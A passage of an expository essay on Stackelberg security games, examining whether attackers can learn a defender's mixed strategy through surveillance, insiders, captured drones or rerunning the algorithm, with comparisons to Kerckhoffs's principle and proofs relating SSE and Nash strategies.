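The surveillance argument fits at least one of the deployed systems poorly. IRIS schedules air marshals, who normally travel in plain clothes so that other passengers won't recognise them. The argument is far more plausible for the airport police, whose checkpoints stand in the middle of the road.

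### From a tally to a belief

Finally, the attacker has to interpret the tally, and there is more than one sensible way to do that. An, Kempe and colleagues assume a Bayesian attacker, who starts with a prior belief about the defender's strategy and updates it after each observation. If the prior treats all mixed strategies as equally likely, then after $\tau$ days the attacker believes that the defender will use allocation $A$ with probability

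$$\frac{o_A + 1}{N + \tau},$$

where $o_A$ is the number of days on which the attacker saw that allocation and $N$ is again the number of possible allocations. Take the police who toss a coin between terminals 1 and 2 and terminals 3 and 4, and suppose that the attacker sees each allocation ten times in 20 days. With six possible allocations, the attacker gives each of these two a probability of 11/26, or 42%. The other 15% goes to four allocations that the police never use.

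That is close enough, but the same rule gives strange results in larger games. With ten guards and a hundred targets, there are so many possible allocations that 20 observations have almost no effect on the prior. Even if the attacker saw a guard at the same target on all 20 days, they would still believe that its coverage was about 10%, while an attacker who trusted the tally would estimate 100%. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but after only 20 days of evidence their estimates still depend heavily on their prior beliefs, which the defender has no obvious way to find out.

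Criminologists have studied the similar question of whether people's beliefs about the risk of punishment follow the actual risk. Pickett and Roche, in *Arrested Development* (2016), point out that deterrence theory depends on this, and suggest that such beliefs may partly be intuitive judgments shaped by mental shortcuts. Kleck, in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* (2016), says the assumption is almost certainly wrong. The evidence is a survey, published by Kleck and three co-authors in 2005, that found a negligible association between perceived and actual risks. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, they interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone and compared the answers with official records. Criminals and non-criminals did not differ significantly in how they saw the risks.

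*Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* describes a field split between those who see the mismatch as a challenge to deterrence theory and those who consider it misleading and uninformative. The survey is also only indirect evidence about security games. It asked about punishment across a whole county, which most people have little reason to study, whereas a terrorist planning to attack an airport has a strong reason to study that airport. The survey does suggest that accurate beliefs don't spread through the population on their own, even among people with a criminal record, so an attacker who wants to know the probabilities will have to make an effort to learn them.

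When offenders do learn about the risks, they may learn from very few cases. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, writes that being punished affects people's estimates of how likely they are to be punished again. For a fare evader, one fine might affect that estimate more than a hundred trips without an inspector.

### Defences that react to events

So far the defender has drawn an allocation each day and kept to it. Surveillance is much less useful when the defence depends on what the attacker does. In the drone game of Mutzari and colleagues, the defender doesn't learn where an attacking drone is until it first strikes a target. From then on, each defending drone's moves depend on its own position, the attacker's last known position and which targets have already been destroyed.

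Suppose one defending drone and one attacking drone operate in a neighbourhood with 20 locations. The attacker can strike four times and has destroyed between one and three targets so far. There are 1,350 possible sets of destroyed targets and 20 possible positions for each drone, which makes 540,000 situations. Many of these cannot arise within the few moves a battery allows, but the defender's strategy needs an instruction for each one that can.

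An attacker doesn't have to know all these instructions. Attacking drones in this game follow a flight path fixed in advance, so to evaluate a path the attacker only needs to know how the defender would react to it. If the attacker strikes on the first of six moves, the path fixes everything about the later situations except where the defending drone is. That leaves at most 20 situations for each of the five remaining moves, or 100 in all. This number is manageable, but all of these situations come after the first strike and never occur on a day without an attack. An attacker who watches a year of such days therefore learns no more about them than one who watches a single day.

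Mutzari and colleagues concede that surveillance would probably not be enough to reveal the mixed strategy in this setting. They argue, however, that an attacker could at least observe how the defender divides its drones between neighbourhoods, and that what remains to be learned about a single drone within a neighbourhood is more compact.

The first part of this reply is reasonable, but even the division between neighbourhoods takes a long time to learn. Their main experiments have four defending drones and 32 neighbourhoods. If the defender covered all the neighbourhoods equally, each would have a drone one day in eight, and a given neighbourhood would have a 7% chance of going 20 days without one. On average, two of the 32 would look undefended to someone who had watched for 20 days, although they were as well protected as the rest.

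The second part of the reply doesn't really help the surveillance argument. A compact strategy is easier to store, compute or steal, but it is no easier to observe before the events that trigger it have happened. An attacker cannot predict from surveillance alone how the drones will react to a first strike.

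## Insiders, reverse engineering and captured hardware

Watching a city on quiet days doesn't show an attacker how its defence drones would react to a first strike. But the instructions for that reaction must exist before the attack, so the attacker could obtain a copy instead. Mutzari and colleagues use this point to defend the full-knowledge assumption in their drone game. They suggest that an attacker might get the defender's code through a cyber attack or from a captured defence drone. The manufacturer's staff, or an employee who developed the defence, might also reveal information. And if the defender uses S2D2, the algorithm Mutzari and colleagues published, the attacker may be able to run it and compute the strategy.

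The standard model assumes that the attacker knows the current probabilities exactly, would notice if they changed, and does not know today's draw. The five routes meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Route | What the attacker may get | How long it stays valid | Would a later change show? | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Anything on the computer, from the algorithm to today's allocation | Until the defender recalculates or redraws | Yes, while the access lasts | Make the draw on a separate machine |
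| Captured drone | The code and that drone's orders, perhaps the whole distribution | Until the next update of the fleet | No | Load each drone with its own orders only |
| Manufacturer's staff | The control software and the drones' limits | Perhaps years | Only changes to the product | Keep the city's data from the manufacturer |
| Developer of the defence | The algorithm, perhaps the inputs and the distribution | Years for the algorithm, less for the rest | Only while still working on it | Limit who sees the inputs |
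| Running the algorithm | A prediction of the distribution | As long as the attacker's inputs are right | Only changes in inputs the attacker knows about | Keep some inputs private |

### Files and the people who handle them

An attacker who steals a file of the coverage probabilities can learn them more precisely than through surveillance. In Sinha and colleagues' four-target game, an attacker who counts guards would need decades to notice that the coverage of target 1 is 0.49 rather than 0.50, while one with the file would see it immediately. The file may also include the plain-clothes officers, whom an outside observer can't count.

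If the computer that holds the probabilities also draws each day's allocation, an attacker with continuing access will see the draw as well. Randomising then does no better than the best fixed allocation, as *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) notes for network monitoring. An attacker with only one old copy of the probabilities can see neither today's draw nor any later changes to the probabilities.

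The attacker in the model has to know the defender's mixed strategy but not the result of the draw. This could be an intruder who reads the planning computer regularly but must choose a target weeks ahead, before the draw is made, or one who never reaches the machine that makes the draw. Both are plausible, but they are much narrower cases than "the attacker has a source inside".

Many insiders don't know the defender's probabilities. Perhaps only a few planners at an airport ever see them, while every officer on duty knows at least one fact about that day's allocation. A bribed or careless officer is therefore more likely to reveal part of a roster than the probabilities. Xu and colleagues mention insiders as a possible source of leaks about which targets are protected that day.

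*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) studies an intruder who moves through a computer network towards a valuable machine. Kouam and Rass say that an attacker with perfect information could represent insider threats or leaks. That attacker learns the exact placement of the detectors. The attacker has no distribution to learn, because they consider only fixed placements, on the grounds that randomised responses are often difficult to implement. Their model of a leak gives good reason to worry about insiders, but little support for the idea that insiders reveal mixed strategies.

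### A captured drone

What an attacker learns from a captured drone depends on where the defender makes the random draw. If a central computer chooses a neighbourhood and a set of instructions for each drone every morning, the captured drone holds only its own assignment for that day. If each drone carries the full table of probabilities and makes its own draw, the attacker gets the whole distribution.

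Even one day's orders would reveal things that surveillance can't, because they include the drone's moves after strikes that nobody has yet made. If the defender randomises mainly over neighbourhoods and uses much the same instructions within each one every day, a single drone could reveal most of how the defence behaves in its neighbourhood. It would reveal little about how often the defender sends a drone there, but Mutzari and colleagues think an attacker could observe that from outside.

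A copied file may leave no trace, but the defender will probably notice a missing drone and can then change the instructions on the others. The attacker would not see that change and might plan an attack against the old defence.

### Computing the strategy from scratch

An attacker who runs S2D2 needs the same inputs as the defender: a map of the city as a network of locations, the value of each location to the attacker, the harm to the defender if it is destroyed, the number of drones on each side, and the payload and battery life of the attacking drones. Computing power is not much of an obstacle, since S2D2 took three and a half hours on one processor for the largest city that Mutzari and colleagues tested.

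The attacker knows its own drones and can easily get maps, and the model assumes that it knows how many drones the defender has. The values of the locations are harder to work out. The attacker knows what each location is worth to itself, but it has to reproduce the estimate of that worth that the defender gave the algorithm, including any mistakes. It must also guess how much the defender cares about each location.

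Wrong inputs can lead to a badly wrong answer. In the four-target game, the defender has two guards and covers the targets with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose the attacker knows all the payoffs but thinks there is only one guard. The calculation then gives coverage of 0, 10%, 33% and 57%. The attacker would expect about 1.4 from each of targets 2, 3 and 4, but only 1 from target 1, even with nobody guarding it. So the attacker would rule out target 1, which is the one the defender is counting on them to attack. The attacker loses almost nothing by this mistake, because all four targets are in fact worth about the same to them, but the defender loses at least 1.5 instead of 0.5.

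The published description of S2D2 also leaves some settings open. One step approximates a curve from its values at a few points, and the defender chooses how many. With three points, S2D2 did worse than a simple greedy defence in one of the six cities for which Mutzari and colleagues set the values by hand, but with ten points it did better in all six. Two defenders could therefore run the same algorithm on the same city and get noticeably different strategies, so an attacker would also have to know the defender's settings.

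Finally, the game may have more than one equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's equilibrium strategy is unique in a restricted class of games that includes the Los Angeles airport game. But An, Tambe and colleagues (2011), in *Refinement of Strong Stackelberg Equilibria in Security Games*, identify important kinds of security game with several equilibria. *Equilibrium Refinement in Security Games with Arbitrary Scheduling Constraints* (2018) calls multiple equilibria "the norm" when resources must follow schedules, as air marshals do.

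It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose there are two guards and three targets, and that target 1 is worth 2 to the attacker even when it is guarded, while the others are worth at most 1. One guard should always be at target 1. The other can divide the days between targets 2 and 3 in any proportion, and every division is an equilibrium. An attacker who solves the game can't work out where the second guard will be. (An and colleagues propose rules for choosing the equilibrium that holds up best if the attacker behaves unexpectedly. A defender who is known to follow such a rule becomes easier to predict again.)

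In this example the attacker doesn't care about the second guard, and this is fairly general. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the Nash equilibria of a security game are interchangeable, meaning any equilibrium strategy for one side is a best response to any equilibrium strategy for the other. They also show that the defender's SSE strategies are all Nash equilibrium strategies if the game has the *SSAS property* ("subsets of schedules are schedules"), which holds when a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. In such games an attacker can compute an equilibrium strategy of their own and attack any target it includes, and the attack will be a best response whichever solution the defender chose.

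So the attacker may be able to attack well without knowing the distribution, but the defender may need the attacker to know it, because several targets are often tied for the attacker and the attacker's calculation gives no reason to pick the one the defender prefers. It also won't reveal the slight reduction in coverage at target 1, unless the attacker knows that the defender makes such adjustments and how large they are.

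The calculation also cannot show how the defender combines the guards, for example whether two dog teams alternate between the same two pairs of terminals or use all six pairs. A stolen file could show this, but this knowledge matters only if the attacker also learns something about the day's draw.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers met the same problem long before anyone studied security games. A cipher has a general method, which is the same for every message, and a key, which the users choose and can change. Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not need to be secret and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. In the modern version, which Petitcolas gives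 in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and the designer should treat everything else as public.

Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. Army commanders who share a system for years cannot change its conventions whenever they want. If the system depends on secret tables, dictionaries or machines, anyone who carries them into battle may lose them there. Kerckhoffs argued that a secret held by many people is therefore at risk in every engagement any of them fights in, even if none of them is corrupt. The argument applies well to a fleet of drones that all carry the same code.

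Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), made the assumption precise. The enemy knows every transformation that the cipher can apply to a message and "the probabilities of choosing various keys", but does not know which key the sender chose. This fits a security game almost word for word:

| Cipher | Security game |
|---|---|
| The possible transformations | The possible allocations |
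| The probabilities of the keys | The mixed strategy |
| The key actually chosen | The realised allocation |

*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) treats keys in a similar way, as part of a player's private state in a game of imperfect information.

Shannon compared the assumption to one in game theory, where the opponent "finds out" the strategy. In a footnote, he described cipher design as a game with two moves. The designer chooses a system, then the codebreaker learns which one and picks a method of attack. The value of the game is the average amount of work needed to break a message. Since the designer wants this high and the codebreaker wants it low, the game is zero-sum.

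Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to discover their system eventually. Whether it is realistic depends on how long discovery takes. An algorithm such as S2D2 may stay in use for years, so it seems wise to assume that attackers will learn it, but probabilities that the defender recalculates every month may be out of date before anyone discovers them. The claim that the assumption is safe is easier to accept in Shannon's zero-sum game than in most security games, where the defender can benefit from an attacker who knows the strategy.

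### Stolen keys and captured letters

Kerckhoffs mentions several leaks that show how useful different kinds of disclosure are to an attacker. The leaks involve ciphers, but the differences between them also apply to patrols.

During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help retake the towns of Mequinenza and Lerida. The thief needed only the current cipher, which was useful until the French changed it. The equivalent in a security game is a stolen roster, which is useful for a day if the police draw a new allocation daily, or for a month if they post the whole month's roster in advance. The thief does not need to know the probabilities in either case.

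The French general Moreau captured coded letters, enough to fill two volumes, from the wagons of the Austrian general Klinglin, who ran a secret correspondence. Klinglin's cipher replaced each letter of the alphabet with a fixed two-digit number, which Kerckhoffs considered no protection, since a reader can work out such a code from the messages. An attacker could similarly estimate a defender's mixed strategy from old rosters. A year of daily rosters contains 365 samples, enough to estimate the coverage of one target to within about 0.07 with 95% confidence, and an attacker who steals them gets all the samples at once. Like a year of surveillance, however, they reveal the present strategy only if the defender has not changed it.

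In 1793 a writer named Dlandol published the keys that French royalists were using to write to supporters abroad, in order to make the ciphers useless. Anyone who learns that a key has leaked can stop using it, so a leak that the defender hears about is much less harmful than a secret theft. The same is true of a leaked roster, as long as the defender has time to draw another one.

### Where the analogy breaks down

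A defender can replace a leaked roster by drawing a new one, just as the users of a cipher can choose a new key, though Kerckhoffs warned that an army should not count on being able to change keys during a long campaign. Replacing a leaked distribution is much harder. The best probabilities depend on the layout of the city, the value of the targets and the number of guards. If none of these has changed and the solution is unique, recalculating will give the same probabilities. Any other distribution would be a worse defence against an attacker who knows it.

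In *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026) model an organisation that randomises over whole encryption algorithms. The probabilities must respect limits on processing power, memory, delay and other factors. These constraints can tightly limit the choice, because if $u$ of them are binding, the best solution uses at most $u$ algorithms. The attacker also sees which algorithm protects a particular target, for example from the exchange that sets up the connection, so the random choice doesn't serve as a secret key. The organisation still needs ordinary secret keys to protect its messages.

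The secrecy of the draw also protects a cipher far better than it protects an airport. A simple substitution cipher has $26!$ possible keys, about $4 \times 10^{26}$, and Shannon calculated that a machine testing a million a second would need trillions of years to find the right one by trying them in turn. In practice, codebreakers solve this cipher quickly by counting letters. If the keys are all equally likely, knowing their probabilities doesn't help the enemy choose between them. With two dog teams and four terminals there are only six allocations, and the attacker doesn't have to guess the right one, only choose a terminal that has no dogs. If the police cover all four terminals equally, any choice succeeds half the time. If the coverage is uneven, the attacker can use the probabilities to find the terminals least likely to have dogs.

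Shannon also considered an enemy who doesn't know the system. A codebreaker who is unsure which of three types of cipher the sender used can treat the type as part of the key and give each type a probability based on their best estimates. Similarly, an attacker in a security game who thinks that the coverage of a terminal is equally likely to be 40% or 60% can treat it as 50%. But that figure is the attacker's belief about the defender's strategy, and it may be wrong.

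Shannon argued that, for ciphers, only extreme errors in the probabilities significantly affect the results. Security games can be much more sensitive to such errors. In the four-target game, a tiny error about target 4 is enough to make the attacker choose the target where an attack harms the defender most.

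## Games in which the attacker's knowledge does not change the best defence

In many security games, the defender can use the same mixed strategy whether or not the attacker knows its exact probabilities, because the best strategy against an attacker who sees it is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. Korzhyk and colleagues proved this for a class of games that includes the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. The result can fail when guards have to follow fixed tours, and it often fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

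### Zero-sum games

Suppose a thief can rob one of two warehouses, which hold goods worth 3 and 1, and the owner has one guard. The thief gets everything in an unguarded warehouse and nothing from a guarded one, and the owner loses whatever the thief gets. If the guard spends three quarters of nights at the first warehouse and a quarter at the second, the thief expects 0.75 from either. With any other split, the thief could expect more than 0.75 from one of them, so this is the owner's minimax strategy.

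This strategy is also the owner's *maximin strategy*, the one with the best worst case, because minimising the thief's gain also minimises the owner's loss. If the thief sees the probabilities, his expected gain and the owner's expected loss are the same at either warehouse, so the tie-breaking rule has no effect and the strategy is also the SSE. It is the Nash strategy too, because if the thief goes to the first warehouse one night in four, the owner loses 0.75 on average wherever the guard stands and has no reason to change the split.

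All four solutions agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game, which Korzhyk and colleagues trace to von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* adds that the SSE and Nash payoffs also coincide if the defender's payoff is the same negative multiple of the attacker's in every outcome, for instance if the owner always loses twice what the thief gains.

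Mutzari and colleagues point out that with a zero-sum model they would not need to assume that the attacker knows the mixed strategy. They reject such a model for their drone game because the two sides may want different things. An attacker may care most about damaging infrastructure, while the defender cares most about civilian casualties. A model without this difference could underestimate the damage.

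In general-sum games, the minimax, maximin, Nash and SSE strategies can differ. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single guard protects three targets. The attacker gets 1 from any uncovered target and 0 from a covered one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The minimax strategy, which is also the Nash and SSE strategy here, covers each target with probability 1/3. The maximin strategy covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which gives the defender an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target is attacked.

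### Rescaling the attacks

Korzhyk and colleagues show that minimax and Nash strategies always agree in a security game by turning the game into a zero-sum one. They keep the attacker's payoffs and replace each of the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's. This changes how much the defender cares about each target, but changing how often the attacker chooses each target can exactly offset that.

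Let $a_i$ be the probability that the attacker chooses target $i$. Let $D_i$ be what the defender gains from having target $i$ covered when the attack comes there, and let $A_i$ be what the attacker loses. If the defender changes the coverage from $c'$ to $c$, its expected payoff in the original game changes by

$$\sum_i a_i\,(c_i - c'_i)\,D_i.$$

In the zero-sum game, the defender's gain from covering target $i$ is $A_i$ instead of $D_i$. So let the attacker there choose target $i$ with probability

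$$\bar a_i = \lambda\, a_i\, \frac{D_i}{A_i},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same change of coverage is then worth $\lambda$ times as much to the defender as before. It therefore helps in one game exactly when it helps in the other, and a best response in one is a best response in the other. The attacker's payoffs haven't changed, and the rescaled attacks fall on the same targets as the originals, so the attacker is still best-responding too. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game thus has a partner in the zero-sum game with the same defender strategy, and the reverse is also true.

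In Sinha and colleagues' four-target game, the two sets of attack probabilities are as follows.

| Target | Coverage in both games | $D_i$ | $A_i$ | Attacks, original game | Attacks, zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 41% | 58% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 6 | 41% | 19% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 8 | 14% | 15% |
| 4 | 2/3 | 8 | 15 | 5% | 8% |

The rest follows from two properties of zero-sum games. Nash and minimax strategies coincide in zero-sum games, and they also coincide in the original game because a minimax strategy depends only on the attacker's payoffs, which are the same in both games. Equilibria are interchangeable in zero-sum games, so they are interchangeable in the original game too. A defender who expects not to be observed can therefore pick any Nash strategy without worrying about which equilibrium the attacker has in mind.

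The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, but the defender's payoff can differ between equilibria. Korzhyk and colleagues give a game with one guard and two targets in which the defender's only Nash strategy is to guard target 1 every day, which leaves the attacker indifferent between the targets. In one equilibrium the attacker always goes to target 1 and the defender gets 1. In another the attacker goes there two thirds of the time and the defender gets 2/3. The defender can't improve its payoff in either equilibrium by switching strategy.

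### From Nash to Stackelberg

A defender whose strategy is observed also aims to influence which target the attacker chooses. Suppose the defender wants the attacker to choose target 1, where an attack does least harm. Under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker will do so as long as no other target gives a higher payoff. The lower the payoffs at the other targets, the more coverage the defender can put on target 1 without driving the attacker away. The defender should therefore minimise the attacker's best available payoff, which is what a minimax strategy does.

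Korzhyk and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose that an SSE strategy lets the attacker expect 2 from its favourite targets, although a minimax strategy would hold the attacker to 1. The defender could instead start from the minimax strategy and remove coverage from those targets until each is worth slightly more than 1. The attacker will then choose one of them, because no other target is worth more than 1. But each is now worth less than 2, so it must have more coverage than it had under the supposed SSE strategy. The defender is therefore better off whichever of them the attacker chooses, so the supposed SSE strategy can't have been the best commitment.

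The proof requires that the defender can remove coverage from some targets without changing it on the rest. The SSAS property guarantees this, because it lets a resource cover only part of its schedule.

SSAS holds for checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. Each checkpoint covers one road, so the only smaller option is to cover nothing, which the police can do by leaving the checkpoint unstaffed. Korzhyk and colleagues say that SSAS also holds for port patrols. It fails for air marshals, because a marshal assigned to a tour must take every flight in it. In principle, a marshal could fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe it. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a small game with tours of this kind in which the SSE and Nash strategies differ, and the difference in the defender's payoff can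 be arbitrarily large.

Under SSAS, every SSE strategy is a Nash strategy, but some Nash strategies are poor commitments. Suppose there are two guards and two targets. The attacker gets 3 from attacking target A when it is covered and 4 when it is uncovered, and gets 0 and 6 from target B. When A is always covered, the attacker can still get 3 there, so any strategy that also covers B at least half the time is minimax. If the defender would much rather have the attack at B, it should cover B exactly half the time and leave the second guard idle otherwise. If it covers B more often, an attacker who can see the probabilities attacks A. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can see them should therefore choose an SSE strategy, not just any Nash strategy.

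When each guard can cover any single target, the answer is usually unique and simple to write down. Let $E$ be the attacker's minimax payoff, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be what the attacker gets from target $i$ when it is uncovered and covered. Then every target with $u_i$ above $E$ gets coverage

$$c_i = \frac{u_i - E}{u_i - v_i},$$

and the rest get none. (The exception is a game where some target pays the attacker exactly $E$ even when it is fully covered, as target A does above.) In the four-target game $E$ is 0, so target 4 gets 10/15, or two thirds. The defender's own payoffs don't appear in the formula. If an attack on target 4 did ten times as much harm, its coverage would stay the same, with or without observation. This is optimal against the attackers in the two models, but a defender who thought the attacker might make a mistake would probably want more guards at target 4.

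The result also concerns only the choice of strategy. In the four-target game, the defender loses more with the same coverage when nobody is watching. Airport police can schedule their dogs without knowing whether anyone is watching, but they may need to know it to decide whether another dog team is worth the money.

Both models idealise the attacker, who either knows the probabilities exactly or behaves as equilibrium theory predicts. Korzhyk and colleagues leave open whether a defender ought to play a Nash strategy when both sides move at once. Their theorem doesn't cover attackers who have misjudged the probabilities from a few samples. A minimax strategy limits the expected gain of any of these attackers to at most $E$ under the true probabilities, but in a general-sum game the defender's loss can still vary a great deal.

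### How often the strategies differ

To see how much SSAS matters in practice, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. They varied the number of guards, simultaneous attacks, available schedules and targets per schedule. They drew payoffs from the integers from −10 to 10, requiring only that coverage help the defender and hurt the attacker. For each game they computed an SSE strategy with DOBSS, then used a linear program to look for attack probabilities that would make it part of a Nash equilibrium.

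With one attack and schedules of one target, the search always succeeded, as the theorem guarantees. With schedules of two or three targets, SSAS no longer held, because a guard had to cover a whole schedule or stay idle. Even so, the SSE strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of schedules grew. A plausible reason is that a defender with many overlapping schedules can usually adjust the coverage of one target by switching between them.

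This is encouraging for the air marshals, who mostly fly tours of two flights and have many tours to choose from. The evidence is weaker than for the airport police, since real tours are not random sets of flights. But the 6% may be an overestimate, because the test checked only one SSE strategy per game, and a game with several might have another that passes.

With two or three simultaneous attacks, the SSE strategy failed the test much more often across a wide range of the other settings. This effect must eventually reverse as the number of attacks increases, because an attacker that can strike every target at once will do so whatever it observes about the defender.

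### Two attacks at once

Korzhyk and colleagues show what goes wrong in an example with three targets and one guard. If the attacker can strike only one target, the defender does best to cover them with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, whether or not the attacker sees those probabilities. Now suppose that the attacker strikes two different targets and each side adds up its payoffs from both.

| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered | SSE coverage | Nash coverage |
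|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 / −11 | 1 / 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | 0 / 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

An attack on target 1 does the defender great harm, and a guard there reduces that harm only slightly, so the guard is useful mainly for deterring the attacker.

This works if the attacker can see the coverage. Target 1 is worth 1 more to the attacker than either of the others when all are unguarded, and full coverage lowers any target's value by 2. To make target 1 no more attractive than the others, the defender must cover it for at least half a day more than either of them. Dividing the remaining half day equally among the three targets gives coverage of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All three are then worth 5/3 to the attacker, who breaks the tie in the defender's favour and strikes targets 2 and 3. The defender expects −2.5 from each attack, or −5 in total.

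If the attacker can't see the coverage, a guard at target 1 canndeter an attack. At most one of the two attacks can fall on target 1, so at least one of targets 2 and 3 is attacked with probability at least 1/2. A guard there saves at least 1.5 on average, whereas a guard at target 1 saves at most 1. The defender therefore never guards target 1 in a Nash equilibrium, and the attacker always strikes it. The defender guards targets 2 and 3 with equal probability, and the second attack is equally likely to fall on either. The defender's expected payoff is −12.5, much worse than −5.

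The attacker gets 4 in this equilibrium and about 3.33 in the SSE. An attacker who can watch the guards would therefore do better if the defender were sure that no attacker could watch them.

The rescaling argument fails because each target can be attacked at most once. In the one-attack version of this game, the Nash attack probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. An attacker with two attacks would need to double them to keep the old coverage optimal for the defender, but target 1 would then need an attack probability of 120%, which is impossible. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the old Nash equilibrium carries over, with the attack probabilities multiplied by the number of attacks, if none of them then exceeds 100%. With three identical targets, for example, each attack probability rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the defender keeps covering the targets equally.

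*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* gives another condition, for intruders who may take several routes through a network at once. If the ratio of $D_i$ to $A_i$ is the same for every target, the attacker still gets its minimax payoff in every Nash equilibrium and does at least as well in the SSE. In the three-target game, the ratio is 1/2 for target 1 and 3/2 for the others, and the attacker does worse in the SSE than in a Nash equilibrium.

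When the attacker can make several attacks, Stackelberg strategies also become harder to compute than Nash equilibria, which reverses the usual order. *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) shows that computing Stackelberg strategies becomes NP-hard. Nash equilibria remain tractable, and *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) sorts them into seven types, with explicit formulas for the probabilities in each. In the three-target game, however, a planner who uses the Nash equilibrium instead of the Stackelberg strategy leaves the most sensitive target unguarded.

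The drone game of Mutzari and colleagues is one of these cases. An attacker sends several drones, and each can strike several times. Mutzari and colleagues note that if the drones were fast enough to reach any target from any other, the game would reduce to a single round with one attacker resource for each strike. Their main experiments use four drones with four strikes each, which would make 16 resources. The game is also not zero-sum, because they deliberately perturb the defender's penalties so that these don't simply match the attacker's rewards. The theorems for a single attack therefore don't justify the full-knowledge assumption here, and the assumption may affect where the defending drones should go.

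### When the defender doesn't know whether anyone is watching

Korzhyk and colleagues model the attacker as seeing the defender's mixed strategy with probability $p_{\text{obs}}$ because, in some games, the best mixed strategy depends on whether the attacker sees it.

A strategy that is both an SSE strategy and a Nash strategy remains an equilibrium choice for every $p_{\text{obs}}$. No other strategy does better when the attacker is watching, because this one is the best commitment, or when the attacker isn't watching, because it is a best response. This result applies to all single-attack games with the SSAS property, so the defender in these games doesn't need to estimate $p_{\text{obs}}$.

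Other games can have stranger solutions. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) studies this abstract game, in which the leader picks a row and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| **Down** | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

If the follower cannot observe the leader's mixed strategy, the leader plays each row half the time, the follower divides its choices between left and right, and the leader gets 0.5. If the follower can observe it, the leader can play up with probability 8/9. The follower is then willing to choose far left, and the leader gets about 9.11. The leader gets the same payoff by playing down with probability 8/9, with the follower choosing far right.

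If the follower observes the mixture 99% of the time, the leader wants to use one of those two lopsided mixtures. But if it always used the first, a follower who saw nothing would guess this and choose far left. The leader could then switch to the second mixture, which earns the same when the follower observes the mixture and more when it doesn't, since down beats up against far left. In the only equilibrium, the leader tosses a coin between the two mixtures and commits to the one that comes up.

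The leader does much worse if it combines the two mixtures into one. On average it plays up half the time, but if it openly committed to playing up half the time, the follower would choose left or right and the leader would get 0.5 instead of about 9. Conitzer distinguishes between committing to a mixed strategy and randomising over what to commit to, and in this game the leader has to do both.

The leader has infinitely many mixtures to choose from, so a computer can't list them all. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr's algorithm starts with a short list, such as the pure strategies, and repeats three steps:

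1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the leader may use only the mixtures on the list.
2. Find the leader's best mixture of any kind against the follower's strategy in that equilibrium. This takes one linear program for each action the follower might choose after observing.
3. If the new mixture does better than the equilibrium, add it to the list and start again. Otherwise stop.

In the game above, the algorithm starts with always up and always down, adds the two lopsided mixtures one at a time, and finds nothing better on the third round. It always stops, because each new mixture is a corner of a region where one reply is best for the follower, and the number of corners is finite. The leader never needs to randomise over more mixtures than it has actions.

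They tested the algorithm on games with 15 actions per side. Some had uniformly random payoffs, and others came from GAMUT, a standard collection of game types. The algorithm usually finished after a few rounds, and the leader rarely had to randomise over mixtures. The leader's payoff rose with $p_{\text{obs}}$. The leader's equilibrium strategy matched a Nash strategy very often and a Stackelberg strategy quite often. In many of the GAMUT games, but not in the uniformly random ones, it matched both, so $p_{\text{obs}}$ made little difference. Neither set consisted of security games, so the results don't show how often a security planner would need the algorithm.

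The planner also has to supply $p_{\text{obs}}$, and it is hard to see where a reliable figure would come from. A rough one may be enough. In the three-target game with two attacks, suppose that an attacker who sees nothing plays the Nash strategy, always striking target 1 and tossing a coin for the other attack. The defender then expects:

| Coverage | If the attacker observes it | If not |
|---|---|---|
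| SSE (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | −5 | −12.83 |
| Nash (0, 1/2, 1/2) | −12.5 | −12.5 |

The SSE coverage gains 7.5 points if the attacker is watching and loses a third of a point if not, so it is the better choice whenever $p_{\text{obs}}$ is above 2/47, or about 4%. A defender who thinks the chance of being observed is between 10% and 90% does not need a more precise estimate.

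## Attackers who see only a few samples

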